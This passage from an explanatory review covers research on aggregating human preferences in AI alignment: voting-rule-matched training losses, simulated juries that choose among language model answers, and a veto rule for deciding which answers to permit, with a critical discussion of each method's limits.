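*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes choosing the training loss to match the voting rule a developer wants. According to the paper, the standard Bradley-Terry loss matches a majority vote on a single pair of alternatives and the Borda count over many.

If a share η of people prefer the first of two answers, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(η/(1 − η)), which is about 0.41 when η is 60 percent. The difference is positive when η is above one half, so the majority's choice gets the higher reward. But with three or more answers, each reward has to fit several comparisons at once, so a large majority on one pair can outweigh a narrow one on another, as Couple's majority over Wall does in the election with 19 voters.

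An and colleagues designed one new loss for Kemeny's rule, which minimises disagreements with the ballots. For each comparison, let g be the reward of the answer that the person chose minus the reward of the other. The loss is

1/(1 + e^(g/τ)).

When τ is small, this is almost 0 if the model agrees with the person and almost 1 if it disagrees, so the total is roughly the number of disagreements. They prove that as τ approaches zero, the best fit approaches the Kemeny ranking, or the closest one that the reward model can produce.

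This loss may be hard to minimise because it is nearly flat when g is far from zero. If the model confidently ranks a pair in the opposite order from people, a small change in the rewards hardly lowers the loss, so training may not correct the mistake. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, keeps rising steadily as such a mistake grows. The proofs cover only the best possible fit, and the authors acknowledge that they did not study whether training finds it.

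Their other loss is meant to reproduce Copeland's rule:

−tanh(k(1/(1 + e^(−g/τ)) − ½)) + (λ/2)g².

The last term, with a small λ, keeps the rewards finite. If k is large, the first term is close to −1 when the model agrees with a person and close to +1 when it disagrees. Adding this term up over all comparisons gives twice the number of disagreements minus a constant, so minimising the sum leads to Kemeny's rule again. An and colleagues prove that their loss favours the majority's choice on any single pair, but they don't prove that it ranks several alternatives by their Copeland scores. Kemeny's and Copeland's rules both put an alternative first if it beats every other by a majority, so they can pick different winners only when no such alternative exists.

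They tested the losses on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives. The two new losses came closer to their target rules than the standard loss, which often failed to pick an alternative that beat all others. But the standard loss also did poorly when the simulated preferences came from a single clear order of quality. The Borda count and Kemeny's rule should agree in that case, so sampling errors or incomplete training probably explain part of the difference. The tests also gave each alternative its own reward, so they did not cover how the new losses work with the features that caused the problem in linear social choice. The paper's summary table lists the standard loss as Pareto optimal, which is true for separate rewards but not for weighted sums.

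### Juries of simulated voters

Developers can also keep a separate model of each voter. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) applies virtual democracy to texts. The kidney exchange study, which Freedman also led, used a single set of scores for everyone. In the new method, software first learns a small number of reward functions that together capture how people's preferences vary. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of these functions, so the software only has to fit a short list of weights for each new person. Freedman cites a finding that ten comparisons can be enough to fit these weights.

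When someone asks a question, the language model writes several candidate answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the answer the user sees. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to their next choice. Language models tend to write clusters of similar answers, and adding a near-copy of an existing answer doesn't change the result under this rule. Plurality can split the vote between the copies, as it did with the two paths that both hit the athlete.

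All the jurors in the experiment were simulated. Freedman invented populations for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by choosing typical weights for six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Three quarters of the 16th-century jurors were traditionalists, with average weights of 1.2 for authority and −1 for equality. Most 21st-century jurors were progressives, with average weights of −0.4 for authority and 1.2 for equality. Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers, and two separate copies of the model rated each answer on the six concerns.

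Each simulated juror then answered 20 pairwise comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise, and software estimated the juror's weights from these answers. On new questions, the fitted models ordered 91 percent of pairs as the true weights did for the 16th century, 86 percent for the 20th and 90 percent for the 21st. These figures are probably higher than they would be for real people, because the simulated jurors decided by exactly the six features that the software used. The test also compared the models with the jurors' noiseless preferences, whereas the food donation models had to predict people's actual, sometimes inconsistent, answers.

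Juries of 30 voted on ten answers to each of three questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. Each jury was either drawn from a single century or mixed, with ten jurors from each of three centuries. Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times and recorded the most frequent winner under each of four voting rules. All four rules had the same most frequent winner in 7 of 9 cases for single-century juries, but for only one of the three questions for mixed juries.

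| Question to the mixed jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda count | Copeland's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should women have the same rights as men? | No (55%) | No (67%) | Extend the vote to women in steps (66%) | Extend the vote to women in steps (66%) |
| Should the husband head the household? | Yes, as a king rules (47%) | Yes, as a king rules (41%) | Yes, but he should listen (70%) | Yes, but he should listen (80%) |
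| Should the state punish witches? | Yes (63%) | Yes (88%) | Yes (93%) | Yes (81%) |

Each percentage is the share of the 200 juries that chose that answer. On women's rights, the voting rule usually decided whether the system rejected equal rights outright or supported giving women the vote. The 16th-century jurors agreed with one another more than the others did, which probably helped their favourite answer under plurality and instant runoff, where first-place rankings matter most. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. Under instant runoff, the most frequent answer on marriage won only 41 percent of the time, so a jury of 30 is too small to represent this population reliably.

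The answer on witches shows a weakness in the simulated voters. Under all four rules, even the 20th-century juries most often voted to punish witches. People in the 20th century mostly opposed witch trials because they didn't believe in witchcraft, not because they gave less weight to purity. A model based only on how strongly an answer appeals to six moral concerns can't represent this factual belief. Freedman acknowledges that the populations are not based on historical data and that the winners for uniform groups largely follow from the chosen weights.

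The experiment was also a weak test of resistance to near-copies. Three of the ten answers on witchcraft made the same case for punishing witches, but their ratings differed slightly, and one was rated at least as high as the other two on every concern. Jurors with positive weights therefore all preferred that one of the three, so the votes did not split.

The method is "adaptive" because developers can regularly recruit new jurors and drop old ones without retraining the language model. Freedman proves an upper bound on how far a jury's values can be from the current population's. If the population's weight vectors move by an average distance of at most δ a year, and the jury includes people recruited in each of the last five years, old opinions add at most 2δ to the error. Including more years makes the jury larger but its opinions older. The bound also includes errors from sampling jurors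 and fitting their weights. It doesn't cover the error that would arise if people began to care about something the fixed reward functions leave out, which recruiting more jurors would not fix.

### Deciding which answers to allow

A voting rule always picks a winner, even if many people find all the candidate answers unacceptable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* studies which alternatives a society should permit, and leaves the final choice to a later step. Each voter scores every alternative and reports which ones are acceptable. The permitted set can include all, some or none of the alternatives.

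The paper's main rule, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, lets a group of voters block an alternative that they all find unacceptable. The group succeeds if its size divided by the number of voters who accept the alternative is greater than 1 minus the share of alternatives that every member likes better.

Suppose 100 voters consider ten answers, and 70 accept a particular answer. Among the 30 who reject it, 24 agree that seven other answers are better. These 24 block the answer because 24/70, about 0.34, is greater than 1 − 0.7. If only 20 agreed, the ratio would be about 0.29 and the answer would remain. A majority vote would permit the answer in both cases.

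A minority of 30 percent can always block about 43 percent of the alternatives (30/70), even if everyone else accepts them all. A minority of 10 percent can block about 11 percent (10/90). The rule also blocks any alternative that more voters reject than accept, because the number who reject it divided by the number who accept it is above 1. An optional second step compares the remaining alternatives by majority votes, adjusted for what voters find acceptable. If there is at least one alternative that all voters accept, only unanimously accepted alternatives survive this step.

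The test on Moral Machine data used the same 137 country models that Baharav and colleagues compared. In each of 60 elections, the alternatives were 100 policies with randomly drawn weights for 24 features. The researchers inferred which policies each country would accept, either by taking the 20 to 40 percent of policies that scored highest for that country or by checking how often a policy agreed with the country's strong opinions. The table shows the acceptance of the least popular policy each rule permitted, as a median over the elections.

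| Rule | Countries accepting the least popular permitted policy |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 52% |
| Veto in proportion to a group's size | 28% |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | 61% |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core with the second step | 100% |

Every election had at least one policy that all 137 countries accepted, which fits the earlier finding that the countries' weight vectors point in similar directions. A simple majority never permitted a policy that a minority could have blocked under a proportional veto. Minority protection therefore made little difference in this test, though pooling each country's answers had already removed disagreement within countries.

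Protecting minorities mattered more in a test with real people's opinions of AI-written answers. In the CoVal dataset, annotators ranked four answers to an ethical question and could flag any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of 319 such elections, a simple majority permitted an answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional veto. By definition, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core never permits such an answer. The researchers counted every unflagged answer as acceptable, which may overstate approval. The test used the annotators' own rankings, so it shows how the rule handles real disagreement but not whether learned models would have predicted that disagreement.

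### What carries over from the 2018 system

The theorem that most voting rules agree on the summary model's ballots, which relies on swap-dominance, also applies to texts. Removing a losing answer also leaves the winner unchanged, as long as the network scores each answer without seeing the others. But both results assume independent noise, which is less plausible for language models because they often produce nearly identical answers.

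Averaging weights also works if all voters share the same fixed features. If developers retrain the features, they must fit everyone's weights again, because the old weights refer to features that no longer exist. Fitting one voter's weights to fixed features is still a concave problem, but learning the features and weights together is not, so the search may stop at a suboptimal solution.

Learned features also have no natural scale. A developer can double one reward function and halve everyone's weight for it without changing any voter's ranking. This is a problem for the angular mean, because its decisions and its proportionality guarantee depend on the scale of the features.

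Designers have less control over which factors affect the decision than in the 2018 system. That system's features are a readable list that a designer can edit, for example to remove gender. Freedman notes that learned reward functions are not inherently interpretable, so there may be no single weight for gender to remove. A designer would have to test for gender's influence indirectly, for example by changing only the gender of the people in a question and checking whether the jury chooses a different answer.
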